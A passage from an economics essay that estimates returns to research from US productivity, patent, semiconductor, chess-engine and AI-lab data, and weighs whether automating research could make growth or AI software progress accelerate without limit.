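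Counting researchers gives a much lower growth rate for research effort. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, define researchers as people in science and engineering jobs whose main activity is research and development. Their number grew by about 2.6% a year between 1960 and 2017. With productivity growth of 1.5% a year, Ekerdt and Wu's representative figure, r is 0.58 instead of 0.27.

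Part of the gap may come from the different periods, and Ekerdt and Wu consider the two series consistent. But the series also measure different things. Dividing all spending by graduates' pay counts money spent on laboratory equipment as if it had hired more researchers. A headcount leaves out equipment, so discoveries due to better equipment are credited to researchers, which raises r. In the conditions for an explosion, research effort comes from people and capital together, so the spending measure fits better in principle, even though it includes films.

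Other rich countries show a similar pattern. According to Ekerdt and Wu, the number of researchers in 18 OECD countries doubled between 1980 and 2010, growing 2.3% a year. Productivity growth stayed at about 1% a year until 2000 and then fell. These figures imply an r of at most about 0.43, with research effort again measured by headcount.

### What counts as productivity

Estimates of productivity depend on how economists measure output and inputs. Erdil and colleagues give an extreme example from China. One study put productivity growth there at 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while a widely used international dataset, which uses a different output series, puts it at about zero.

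US output figures are less controversial, but economists still have to decide how much growth to attribute to capital, education and a better allocation of resources. For example, when employers stop excluding talented people from certain professions, output and measured productivity rise without any new ideas. If such changes supplied 0.4 points of the 1.41% annual growth, ideas supplied only about 1% a year, and r falls from 0.27 to 0.20.

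Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that no reasonable adjustment would change their basic result. They are right that research productivity fell. For it to have stayed constant, productivity growth would have had to rise 23-fold, and no plausible correction is that large. But an adjustment would still change the estimate of r, which is proportional to the productivity growth attributed to ideas.

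The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts that research effort has risen without speeding up growth, but disputes that inherent diminishing returns to research are the only possible explanation. Regulation or cultural resistance might also increasingly keep good ideas from raising output. The essay argues that many combinations of parameters fit the data equally well, and that Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole decline in research productivity to β by assumption.

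One of those parameters, the effect of ideas on productivity, does not matter here. If a 1% increase in the stock of ideas raises productivity by 2% instead of 1%, the estimates of β and r already include the difference, because they describe measured productivity. An obstacle that grows over time would lower β and raise r. If growing bureaucracy made research 1% less effective every year, it would explain one point of the 5.1% annual decline, so β would be 2.5 and r would be 0.40. Reducing β to zero would require research to have become 5.1% less effective every year since the 1930s for reasons unrelated to the stock of ideas.

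### Are researchers getting worse on average?

Ekerdt and Wu suggest that the average ability of researchers may have fallen as more people went to college. College graduates were about 10% of the US labour force in 1960 and about 37% in 2017. If the most able people were already going to college in 1960, the additional graduates were less able on average, and some of them became researchers. Research productivity would then fall even if ideas were no harder to find. This effect would stop once the share of people in research stopped rising, whereas a positive β permanently limits growth.

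Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings. They found that researchers who left for other work had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less able than the average researcher. Pay also became more unequal among researchers and among other graduates, as one would expect if both groups came to include a wider range of ability. They matched these patterns with a model in which people choose whether to go to college and whether to do research. In the model, the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, almost entirely because of the expansion of college education.

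The updated estimate in Ekerdt and Wu's July 2026 appendix is a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. (The American Economic Review lists the paper as forthcoming.) Adjusting earnings for gender and race changes this by only 0.1 percentage points. If the higher share of researchers among immigrants is entirely due to greater ability, the fall since 1970 is 31.7% instead of 37.6%. But this assumption would put the average immigrant's research ability at the 95th percentile of people born in the United States, which Ekerdt and Wu consider implausible.

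Data on patents and test scores support the same conclusion. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. Scores on a military aptitude test also fell between two generations of scientists and engineers, but not among other workers. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the patent evidence could have another explanation. New inventors may have more to learn before they reach the frontier, and so may produce less early in their careers without being any less able. This extra learning would be a reason for β to be positive rather than a reason to correct it.

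The model's weakest point is its assumption that pay became more unequal only because ability did. If superstar salaries or changes in technology also widened the pay gaps, the model overstates the fall in ability. When the measured rise in inequality is 1% smaller in both groups, the estimated fall in ability shrinks by about 1.5%. In the model's favor, it implies that falling ability reduced the extra pay of college graduates by about as much as an independent study had found.

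A fall of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, so ability-adjusted research effort grew by 1.4% a year instead of 2.6%. In Ekerdt and Wu's calculation, which sets λ to 1, this lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93 and raises r from 0.58 to 1.08. The same correction should apply to the series that Bloom and colleagues use, though the effect is smaller because that series grows faster. If the average graduate becomes less able, average pay rises less than the price of a given amount of ability, so the money buys less research than it seems to.

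| Measure of research effort | Growth of research effort | Growth of productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending divided by graduates' pay | 5.15% a year | 1.41% a year | 0.27 |
| The same, adjusted for ability | 3.95% a year | 1.41% a year | 0.36 |
| Number of researchers | 2.6% a year | 1.5% a year | 0.58 |
| The same, adjusted for ability | 1.4% a year | 1.5% a year | 1.08 |

The threshold for an explosion from automating research alone is labour's elasticity, about 0.5 to 0.65. Both spending-based estimates are below that range. The estimate based on a plain headcount is within it, and the estimate based on an ability-adjusted headcount is well above it.

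The figure of 1.08 is probably too high, because it leaves out research equipment and is based on steady productivity growth. If productivity growth fell by a third between 1960 and 2017, β would be 1.4 and r about 0.7. If λ were also 0.5, r would be just over 0.5, at the bottom of the threshold range.

Still, the adjustment for ability is especially relevant to AI, because a company can run more copies of an AI researcher without the fall in ability that may come with recruiting more people. An r that includes this fall would therefore understate what additional machines could achieve. The spending-based value of 0.36, which allows for both ability and equipment, is the most suitable of the four for testing the conditions for explosive growth. It is about a tenth higher than the 0.32 in the earlier examples, but still too low for an explosion if machines take over only research. If machines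 also did all the work in production, r would only have to exceed the share of land and natural resources, which is 0.05 to 0.10, and every value in the table does.

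## Duplication and spillovers in cross-country and patent studies

US data give a fairly precise estimate of r but cannot separate λ from β, because research effort and productivity rose together so smoothly. Comparing countries gives more variation, since some expanded research decades before others. Patents also help because the number of new patents each year, unlike productivity growth, is never negative. Economists have used both kinds of data to estimate λ separately from the spillover exponent φ, which equals 1 − β. Taken at face value, the average results imply an r of about 1, which is three times the US figure and high enough for growth to explode if machines took over only research.

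### Regressions on patents

Suppose that each patent is one new idea. In logarithms, the research equation becomes

log N = constant + φ log P + λ log R

where N is the number of new patents in a year, P is the stock of earlier patents and R is research effort. If two countries have the same stock but one does 1% more research, that country should produce λ% more patents. If they do the same research but one has a 1% larger stock, it should produce φ% more.

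Ang and Madsen (2009), in *Can Second-Generation Endogenous Growth Models Explain The Productivity Trends and Knowledge Production*, estimated this equation for China, India, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan between 1953 and 2006. N was the number of patent applications by domestic residents. P was the sum of past applications, depreciated at 15% a year, and R was either inflation-adjusted research spending or the number of research workers. They preferred patents to productivity partly because two economies with the same knowledge can have very different productivity if one uses its resources better.

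*Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (Herzer 2020), a review of 17 studies of this general kind, reports the results of the version published in 2011. That version's estimates of φ were all very close to 1 and statistically indistinguishable from it. Its estimates of λ were below 0.1, and some had the wrong sign. So a large patent stock went with many new patents, while extra research seemed to add almost nothing.

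Other samples produce different estimates. Furman, Porter and Stern (2002) used patents from 17 OECD countries between 1973 and 1996 and estimated φ to be far below 1 in some of their equations. Hu and Mathews (2005) used the same variables for five Asian economies and always found a φ above 1. In most of the patent studies that Herzer reviews, λ is well above 0.1, and in a few it exceeds 1.

### Two meta-analyses

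Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates of φ. The average was about 0.8, and they found no evidence of publication bias. Estimates tend to be higher when the regression includes foreign research or knowledge, and lower in regional data, in samples of rich countries only, and in studies that measure existing knowledge by something other than the patent stock.

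The average is uncertain. *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), an earlier version of the study, also reports an average below 1, but its confidence interval extends above 1, the value of φ at which ideas do not get harder to find.

The companion study, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), put the average λ at around 0.2. Doubling research effort would then raise the pace of discovery by only 15%. This time there was some evidence of publication bias, so the true average is probably lower. Estimates of λ are higher when economists measure research by the number of people doing it, and lower in samples that include only rich countries.

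Estimates from rich countries matter most, because these countries do most of the world's research and cannot grow by copying others. Both exponents are lower in these estimates, and a lower value of either one reduces r.

### What the averages imply for r

With λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8, β is also 0.2 and r is 1. But β is a small difference between two larger numbers, so small errors in φ have a large effect on r:

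| φ | r if λ = 0.1 | r if λ = 0.2 | r if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.95 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

The threshold for an explosion from automating research alone is about 0.5 to 0.65. The middle column is above that range even when φ is 0.7, but the left column crosses it only if φ is above 0.8.

Combining an average λ from one meta-analysis with an average φ from another is also risky. Suppose one study finds λ = 0.3 and φ = 0.6, so r is 0.75, and a second finds λ = 0.1 and φ = 1, so r is infinite. The averages are 0.2 and 0.8, which give an r of 1, but neither study supports that value.

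Even if r is 1, the low λ makes the explosion extremely slow. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year, labour's elasticity is 0.6, and automation multiplies research effort by ten. Productivity growth immediately rises to only about 1.6%, because 10^0.2 is 1.58. The loop gain is 1/0.6, or 1.67, so growth accelerates without bound. But productivity is still growing by only 2% a year a century after automation, and the formula for the explosion date implies that it becomes infinite after roughly 475 years.

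### Why φ is 0.8 in patent data and −2.1 in US productivity data

Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 is equivalent to a φ of −2.1, which implies that past discoveries hinder today's researchers. This seems to directly contradict the patent studies, which imply that past discoveries help them a great deal.

Part of the explanation is that the patent stock consists of past patents, so it is correlated with new patents by construction. If a country's patents grow by 3% a year and the stock depreciates by 15%, the stock is always about 5.7 times the latest year's patents. A country with twice as many new patents then has twice the stock. In a sample of such countries, the regression gives a φ of 1 and a λ of zero, even if earlier inventions don't help later inventors. Countries patent at different rates for many lasting reasons, including their patent laws and their mix of industries, and the stock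 reflects all of them.

The meta-analyses show some signs of this problem. Estimates of φ are lower when knowledge is measured by something other than the patent stock. In the 2017 version, they were also lower when economists used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on changes in a variable that come from an outside cause. The same method raises estimates of λ. One would expect this pattern if ordinary regressions overstate φ and understate λ. Correcting these two errors moves r in opposite directions, so the net effect is unclear.

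Another difficulty is that the patent stock can grow faster than productivity. Herzer calculates that the US stock of patent applications grew by 2.8% a year from 1980 to 2014. If productivity had grown that fast, output per worker would have risen by 4.3% a year, but it rose by 1.6%. Productivity therefore grew by only about 0.37% for each 1% of growth in the patent stock.

That ratio can be used to convert the exponents. Let ψ be the percentage rise in productivity for each 1% rise in the patent stock, so that A = P^ψ. The growth rate of A is ψ times that of P, and P is A^(1/ψ). Substituting into the research equation gives

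growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^(β/ψ)

The exponent λ is unchanged, β becomes β/ψ and r becomes ψr. With ψ = 0.37, the average β rises from 0.2 to 0.54, and r falls from 1 to 0.37. The value to use in the conditions for an explosion is r = 0.37, because output, and therefore investment in machines, depends on productivity, not the number of patents.

Most of the remaining gap comes from λ. Bloom and colleagues assume that it is 1. With a λ of 0.2 instead, their formula gives a β of 1.04, or a φ of about zero. Without its allowance for the slowdown in productivity growth, β would be 0.54, the same as in the converted patent estimate. The two values of φ can therefore be connected in three steps:

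| Estimate | φ | r |
|---|---|---|
| Average of patent studies (λ = 0.2) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Converted from patents to productivity | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Including the slowdown in US productivity growth | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| With λ raised from 0.2 to 1 | −2.1 | 0.32 |

The exact match at the second step is partly luck, since the patent figures begin in 1980 and the productivity figures in the 1930s. ψ is also not fixed. The number of US patents has more than quadrupled since 1980 with no lasting change in growth, and the increase may reflect changes in the law or in firms' habits more than in inventiveness. Still, the calculation shows that φ can differ by almost three between two sources with similar values of r. The r of 1 comes mainly from treating patents as if they were productivity.

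### Tests of semi-endogenous against Schumpeterian growth

A separate group of studies asks whether β is positive at all. The main rival to the semi-endogenous model is Schumpeterian growth theory, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. It is the attempt described in the first section to keep β at zero by letting the number of products grow with population. An equation that covers both is

growth rate of A = (R/Q^κ)^λ / A^β

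where Q is the number of products and κ measures how far additional products dilute research. (Most of these studies use the letter β for κ.) The theories differ in two exponents:

| Theory | β | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Romer's 1990 model | 0 | 0 |
| Schumpeterian | 0 | 1 |
| Semi-endogenous | Above 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid | Above 0 | Between 0 and 1 |

Since nobody can count products reliably, economists usually replace Q with employment, population or GDP. R/Q is then research intensity, such as the share of workers who are researchers. In Schumpeterian theory, constant research intensity produces constant growth.

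The usual tests are based on how the series move over decades. A series is stationary if it keeps returning to the same average. Productivity growth in rich countries is roughly stationary, so Schumpeterian theory implies that research intensity should be too. Semi-endogenous theory instead implies that log A − r log R is stationary. Productivity (A) and research effort (R) can then each rise without limit, but log A and log R are cointegrated, meaning that this combination of them keeps returning to the same average.

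The early tests favoured Schumpeterian theory. Ha and Howitt (2007) used US data from 1950 to 2000 and found that research intensity was stationary, while productivity and research effort were not cointegrated. Jakob Madsen's *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian Growth Models* (2008) reached the same conclusion using data for 21 OECD countries from 1965 and for 14 from 1900. When he regressed productivity growth on research intensity and the growth of research effort, intensity had a significant positive coefficient in most regressions, while the growth of research effort was usually insignificant or had the wrong sign.

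Ang and Madsen extended the argument to six Asian economies. Growth in research spending tended to slow there while productivity growth stayed about the same, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which the first drives the second. But these economies were catching up with richer ones for most of the period. If much of their progress came from foreign technology, their own research effort may be little evidence for or against either theory.

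Of the 17 studies in Herzer's review, nine support Schumpeterian theory, three support the hybrid, and one supports the semi-endogenous model. Another is evidence against the semi-endogenous model but not for its rival, and the other three fit none of the theories. Herzer nevertheless argues that the majority is probably wrong.

Herzer's simplest objection is that research intensity has plainly risen. The share of American workers who are researchers roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. A standard test classifies even this series as stationary if it accounts for one previous year, but not if it accounts for four. Some of the research data also have large gaps, which the economists filled by interpolation. For China, Ang and Madsen had no research figures for 1953–1959 or 1961–1977. If the interpolated values differ much from the true ones, a real link between research and productivity may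 not show up.

A positive coefficient on research intensity does not rule out the semi-endogenous model either. When a country moves more of its workers into research, its research effort grows faster for a while, so the model also predicts faster growth during the change. Rejecting it requires evidence that the extra growth persists after intensity stops rising.

Herzer's test uses official counts of researchers, with no interpolated values, for the United States from 1981 to 2014 and for 19 other OECD countries. It calculates productivity with α set to one third and labour adjusted for hours and education. In both samples, research intensity was not stationary, and productivity was cointegrated with the number of researchers. The number of researchers was not cointegrated with total employment, which counts against both the Schumpeterian and the hybrid models.

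The long-run relationship gives r directly:

| Sample | r | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.374 | 0.012 |
| 19 other OECD countries | 0.168 | 0.025 |

The US value is close to the 0.32 and 0.36 from the previous section. Its standard error looks too small, because it doesn't account for the possibility that some other trend, such as better management, raised productivity over the same 34 years. The figure for the other countries is probably too low for the world as a whole, because it leaves out discoveries that helped all 19 countries. It relates each country's productivity to its own researchers, after removing the average movement of all 19 countries in each year.

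Herzer also reports values of φ similar to those from patents, 0.66 for the United States and 0.93 for the other countries, with a λ of 0.13 and 0.01 respectively. These values come from the speed at which productivity returns to its long-run relationship with research after departing from it, and they should not be read as exponents in the research equation. In the US data, 34% of any gap closes within a year, and Herzer takes β to be 0.34. But the research equation implies that the gap closes at β times the growth rate of productivity. If productivity grows by 1% a year, a speed of 34% requires a β of 34 and a λ of about 13, so doubling research effort would speed up discovery several thousand times. Recovery from recessions is a much more plausible explanation for such a fast return.

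The cause is that economists in much of this literature put the growth rate itself, rather than its logarithm, on the left side of the research equation, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. When growth is about 1% a year, this approximation makes both λ and β appear roughly a hundred times too small, so a true λ of 1 would be estimated as about 0.01. Madsen's estimates of λ, which are mostly below 0.04, are therefore not evidence of heavy duplication. Ang and Madsen mention avoiding this approximation as an advantage of using patents. The ratio r is unaffected because the error shrinks both exponents by the same factor.

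Herzer's conclusion depends on how one measures research. Neither theory passed the tests when Herzer used research spending, adjusted for general inflation, instead of the number of researchers. Herzer attributes this to the price index, because researchers' pay does not follow other prices. However, *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* also found evidence for the semi-endogenous model and against a β of zero, using US data on productivity, research intensity and employment from 1953 to 2014. It forecasts that growth in output per worker will fall to between zero and 1.1% a year in the long run.

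The evidence now leans towards a positive β, at least in rich countries. The rise in research intensity is clear without a statistical test, and growth did not rise with it. Schumpeterian theory could still hold only if the number of products grew faster than employment, or if something else held growth back.

### If φ were exactly 1

When φ is 1, β is zero and r is infinite. This is the case in Romer's model, where extra products do not dilute research and the growth rate of productivity is proportional to R^λ. Any feedback from output to research makes growth explosive, however small capital's share in research. Today's economy already has such feedback, but it could be too weak to notice. With λ at 0.05, capital's share in research at 0.1 and labour's elasticity at 0.6, each doubling of productivity would raise its growth rate by about 0.6%, for example from 1% to 1.006% a year.

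If machines did all the research, each doubling of productivity would raise the growth rate by 6%, and productivity would become infinite after about 1,200 years. With a λ of 0.5, it would take 120 years. So if φ were exactly 1, growth in this model would explode for any positive λ, but the date would depend on λ, which the productivity regressions do not measure reliably.

In Schumpeterian theory the outcome also depends on what determines the number of products, Q. If Q grows with population, machine researchers can multiply without adding products. Research per product then rises without limit, and growth explodes as in Romer's model. If Q grows with output, and people spend a constant share of output on research machines, the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, so research per product and the growth rate stay constant. Growth would accelerate only if the machines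 also became better at research as technology improved.

Economists have used both employment and GDP as proxies for Q, because research, products and population all grow in proportion in the long-run equilibrium of these models. Automated research would break that proportion, so past data are a poor guide to which measure is right. The choice also matters in the hybrid model. If the number of products follows output and κ is 0.5, half of any growth in research goes to keeping up with new products. Fully automated research then produces an explosion only if r/2 exceeds labour's elasticity, so r would have to be above 1.2 if that elasticity is 0.6.

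## Returns to research in computer hardware and software

The spending-based estimates of r for the US economy run from 0.25 to 0.36, while most estimates for computing lie between about 0.8 and 5. Computing matters more than other fields because AI systems consist of hardware and software, and software that does its own research can improve ever faster if r is above 1. But computing researchers have also had far more computing power every year, so it is hard to tell how much adding researchers alone would have achieved.

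### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35% a year. This rate and the growth rates below are compounded continuously, so 35% comes to 41% over twelve months. To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and divided the total by graduates' pay. This measure rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year.

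Their formula for the whole economy also works here. Growth in chip density neither rose nor fell, so with λ set to 1,

β = 6.8/35 = 0.19

and r is about 5.

The field's r is 16 times that of the whole economy, even though it needs 18 times as many researchers to keep up its pace, because the technology advanced so far in the meantime. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. In the whole economy, a 23-fold rise in research effort went with only a 3.3-fold rise in productivity. Each doubling of chip density therefore raised the research needed for the next doubling by about 14%, whereas each doubling of US productivity raises the research needed for the next one 8.6-fold.

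Research productivity for corn seed fell by 9.9% a year, not much faster than the 6.8% for chips, but yields of the main US crops grew by only about 1.5% a year. Dividing 9.9 by 1.5 gives a β of nearly 7 for corn and an r of about 0.15.

If growth had settled at its long-run rate, the value of 5 does not depend on setting λ to 1, because halving λ would also halve β. The estimate is weak, however, because growth would also look steady if research hardly mattered. Suppose λ is only 0.1 and r is 10. Growth in chip density would then have sped up by only about 15% over the whole period, from 35% a year to 40%. A law stated as "approximately every two years" is too imprecise to rule that out. As with the US productivity data, two smooth upward trends cannot show that one caused the other.

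### Which researchers count

The 18-fold increase includes a lot of research unrelated to packing transistors more tightly. Semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's total in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that plausible corrections could eliminate the increase.

Their first correction, which Bloom and colleagues had already tried, counts each firm's research only in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. This cuts the increase in research effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. The other three corrections are hypothetical. If half of semiconductor research now goes into other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the increase falls to 4-fold. If the most talented engineers have moved into software, and the average semiconductor researcher has fallen from the 99.75th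 percentile of ability to the 99.25th, each might produce a quarter as many ideas, which leaves no increase. And if age and bureaucracy have made the firms' research half as effective, effective research effort has fallen to half its starting level.

Guzey and colleagues do not believe this last result, and offer it only to show how fragile the original figure is. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really thinks the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

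The dispute looks different when the question is the size of r. The next table divides 35% by the growth rate of each series.

| Measure of research effort | Change, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Broad measure, conglomerates given less weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Semiconductor patents only | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
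| Excluding other uses of semiconductors | 4-fold | 3.2% | 11 |
| Adjusted for talent | None | 0% | Infinite |
| Adjusted for bureaucracy | Halved | −1.6% | β is negative |

Every correction that Guzey and colleagues propose raises r. If they are right, the evidence that ideas get harder to find is weaker, and the case for accelerating hardware progress is stronger. The only series that lowers r much is Intel's own research, which is misleading because Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the growth in the series reflects the rise of one company.

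They also object to the choice of unit. If an idea is defined as adding a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, a researcher in 2014 was about 64,000 times as productive as one in 1971. That is consistent with a β of 0.19, since absolute improvements per researcher grow whenever β is below 1. The unit does matter in another way, because transistor counts don't measure useful computing. If useful performance had grown only half as fast as density, r would be 2.5.

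An r anywhere in this range allows for strong feedback. Suppose AI systems take over the human part of chip research, running on a stock of chips that costs the same every year but gets better. With an r of 5, growth would accelerate even if their work accounted for only slightly more than 20% of research effort (measured by elasticity) and the laboratories never expanded. But a better chip must be manufactured before it can do any research, often in a new factory, and transistors cannot keep shrinking forever. Software has neither of these constraints, which is why its r has attracted more attention.

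### A chess program

The best software data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil and colleagues measured its efficiency from 2013 to 2024 as the reduction in computing needed to play at a given strength. Developers estimate how many points each new version gains on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, and a gain of about 99 points equals the effect of doubling the computing time. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, a network of computers that checks whether proposed changes improve the program.

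Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4. Maximum likelihood gives a very different answer:

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The ratio of growth rates is too high because Stockfish was far from steady growth. With an r of 0.825, a 23% rise in testing each year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19%. The rest of the 55% average came from the starting point. With the fitted exponents and no random shocks, the research equation produces that average only if efficiency quadruples in the first year and rises by just a third in the eleventh. Dividing the averages counts the easy early gains as if growth in testing had produced them.

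Luck also explains part of the gap. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions, and efficiency rose sharply. Erdil and colleagues chose a form of random shock that allows occasional large increases, so they do not have to attribute the whole increase to the number of tests.

Efficiency and testing did not rise in step, unlike the US productivity series, so these data can separate λ from β. The hypothesis that testing has no effect has a p-value of 0.004. But when fitted to the first 80% of the data, the model predicted the rest only slightly better than one that ignores testing. Volunteers may also run more tests when the program looks easy to improve, which could bias r in either direction.

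A 95% interval for r runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, which includes the threshold of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article that accompanied the paper, calls the result weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration and gives it more weight than the other software cases. The article pays too little attention to the input measure, which counts experiments rather than programmers. The r of 0.825 therefore measures the returns to running more experiments, which need computers. An AI that could write code but not obtain more computers might get lower returns.

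### Four fields with one observation each

Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years for four other kinds of software: computer vision; reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error; SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once; and linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints such as budgets and capacities. They measured research effort in each field by the number of people who published papers on it.

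| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Ratio of growth rates | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

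All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The data for SAT solvers are also the weakest. Their doubling time of two years is taken from Moore's law, based on a remark in another paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

The estimates depend heavily on the initial distributions, which give λ, β and r a median of 1 each. In every field the final median for r lies between 1 and the ratio of growth rates, which suggests that the method mostly pulls the ratio towards that starting value. The final medians for λ run from 1.26 to 2.14, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of discovery. In Stockfish, where the data could determine λ, it was 0.39, and the ratio of growth rates was almost three times too high as an estimate of r. If the ratio for computer vision had the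 same error, its r would be about 0.5, though there is no particular reason to expect that it does.

The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. The one for computer vision measures the computing needed to train a system, and the one for reinforcement learning measures how many attempts a program needs to learn a task. The condition r > 1 strictly applies only to the computing needed to run a trained system, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of computers can support.

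### Language models and the companies that build them

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended this work to language models, first by repeating the method of counting papers. Their central estimate for language models was above 1 and higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but the ranges were wide and overlapped.

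Published papers are a poor measure of what happens inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure the inputs directly, with data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They treat research effort as a combination of researchers and computing power:

R = C^γ N^(1−γ)

Here N is the number of staff, C is the computing power they use for research, and γ is capital's share in research, as before. If software improves at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of R. These are their figures:

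| Quantity | Growth rate | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Ho and Whitfill set γ to the share of research spending that goes to computing. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59%. It is about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff but includes their equity and a broader range of research computing. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 67%. Research effort then grew at a rate of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

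The estimate of r is close enough to 1 for small corrections to matter. OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate. But the figures also omit purchased training data, on which AI companies now spend billions of dollars. If that spending has grown faster than the other inputs, the estimate is too high.

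### Computing power for experiments

A more serious problem is that computing power grew even faster than staff. An economist who counted only the staff would divide 1.1 by 0.85 and get an r of 1.3, safely above the threshold, but would be crediting researchers with gains that came from having the computing power to run more and larger experiments. Counts of authors or papers have the same problem, because researchers had better computers every year. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because faster machines let researchers try more complex ideas.

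Counting computing power as an input corrects the estimate of r, but it also changes the condition for an explosion. Suppose AI systems replace the staff and the stock of computers stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency doubles N and leaves C unchanged, so research effort rises by a factor of only 2^(1−γ). Growth then accelerates if

(1 − γ) r > 1

With γ at 0.67, this cuts every estimate to a third. For example, an r of 0.96 becomes 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that all their estimates, including those from papers, fall below 1.

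The formula assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of experiments. If both are indispensable, a fixed stock of computers stops the acceleration whatever r is. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data from four AI companies, but two versions of their model gave opposite results. Forethought (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accepts that fixed computing power and long training runs would slow progress, but argues that AI researchers could plausibly find ways around both.

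Ho and Whitfill think experiments would resolve the disagreement, but more statistics of this kind will not. A company could randomly assign researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare how much each group improves its software. Other experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and how much progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. These experiments would be expensive, and if the answer depends on what happens at the largest scale, only a few companies could afford to run them.

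They also doubt that the research equation holds so far outside the conditions Jones designed it for, in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year. The equation has no limit on how much work people can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though real experiments take time. It also leaves out how clever the researchers are, but an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably discover very little.

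### How fast is software improving?

The estimate of 0.96 relies on software efficiency tripling each year, and newer measurements are mostly higher. They measure how quickly the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Ho (2026) collects them in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A 2025 study by Ho and co-authors found a 6-fold improvement a year with its main method and 10-fold or 20-fold with others. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3-fold, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 40-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold. Ho's own guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

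Combining these rates with the OpenAI figures gives the following values of r:

| Software improvement per year | r | (1 − γ) r, with computers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 20-fold | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Software would have to improve about 33-fold a year for progress to accelerate with a fixed stock of computers. This threshold depends heavily on computing's share of research spending. It is about 15-fold if the share is 59% and about 115-fold if it is 75%. Ho's central guess is below the threshold in each case, but the range around it leaves open whether software improves fast enough.

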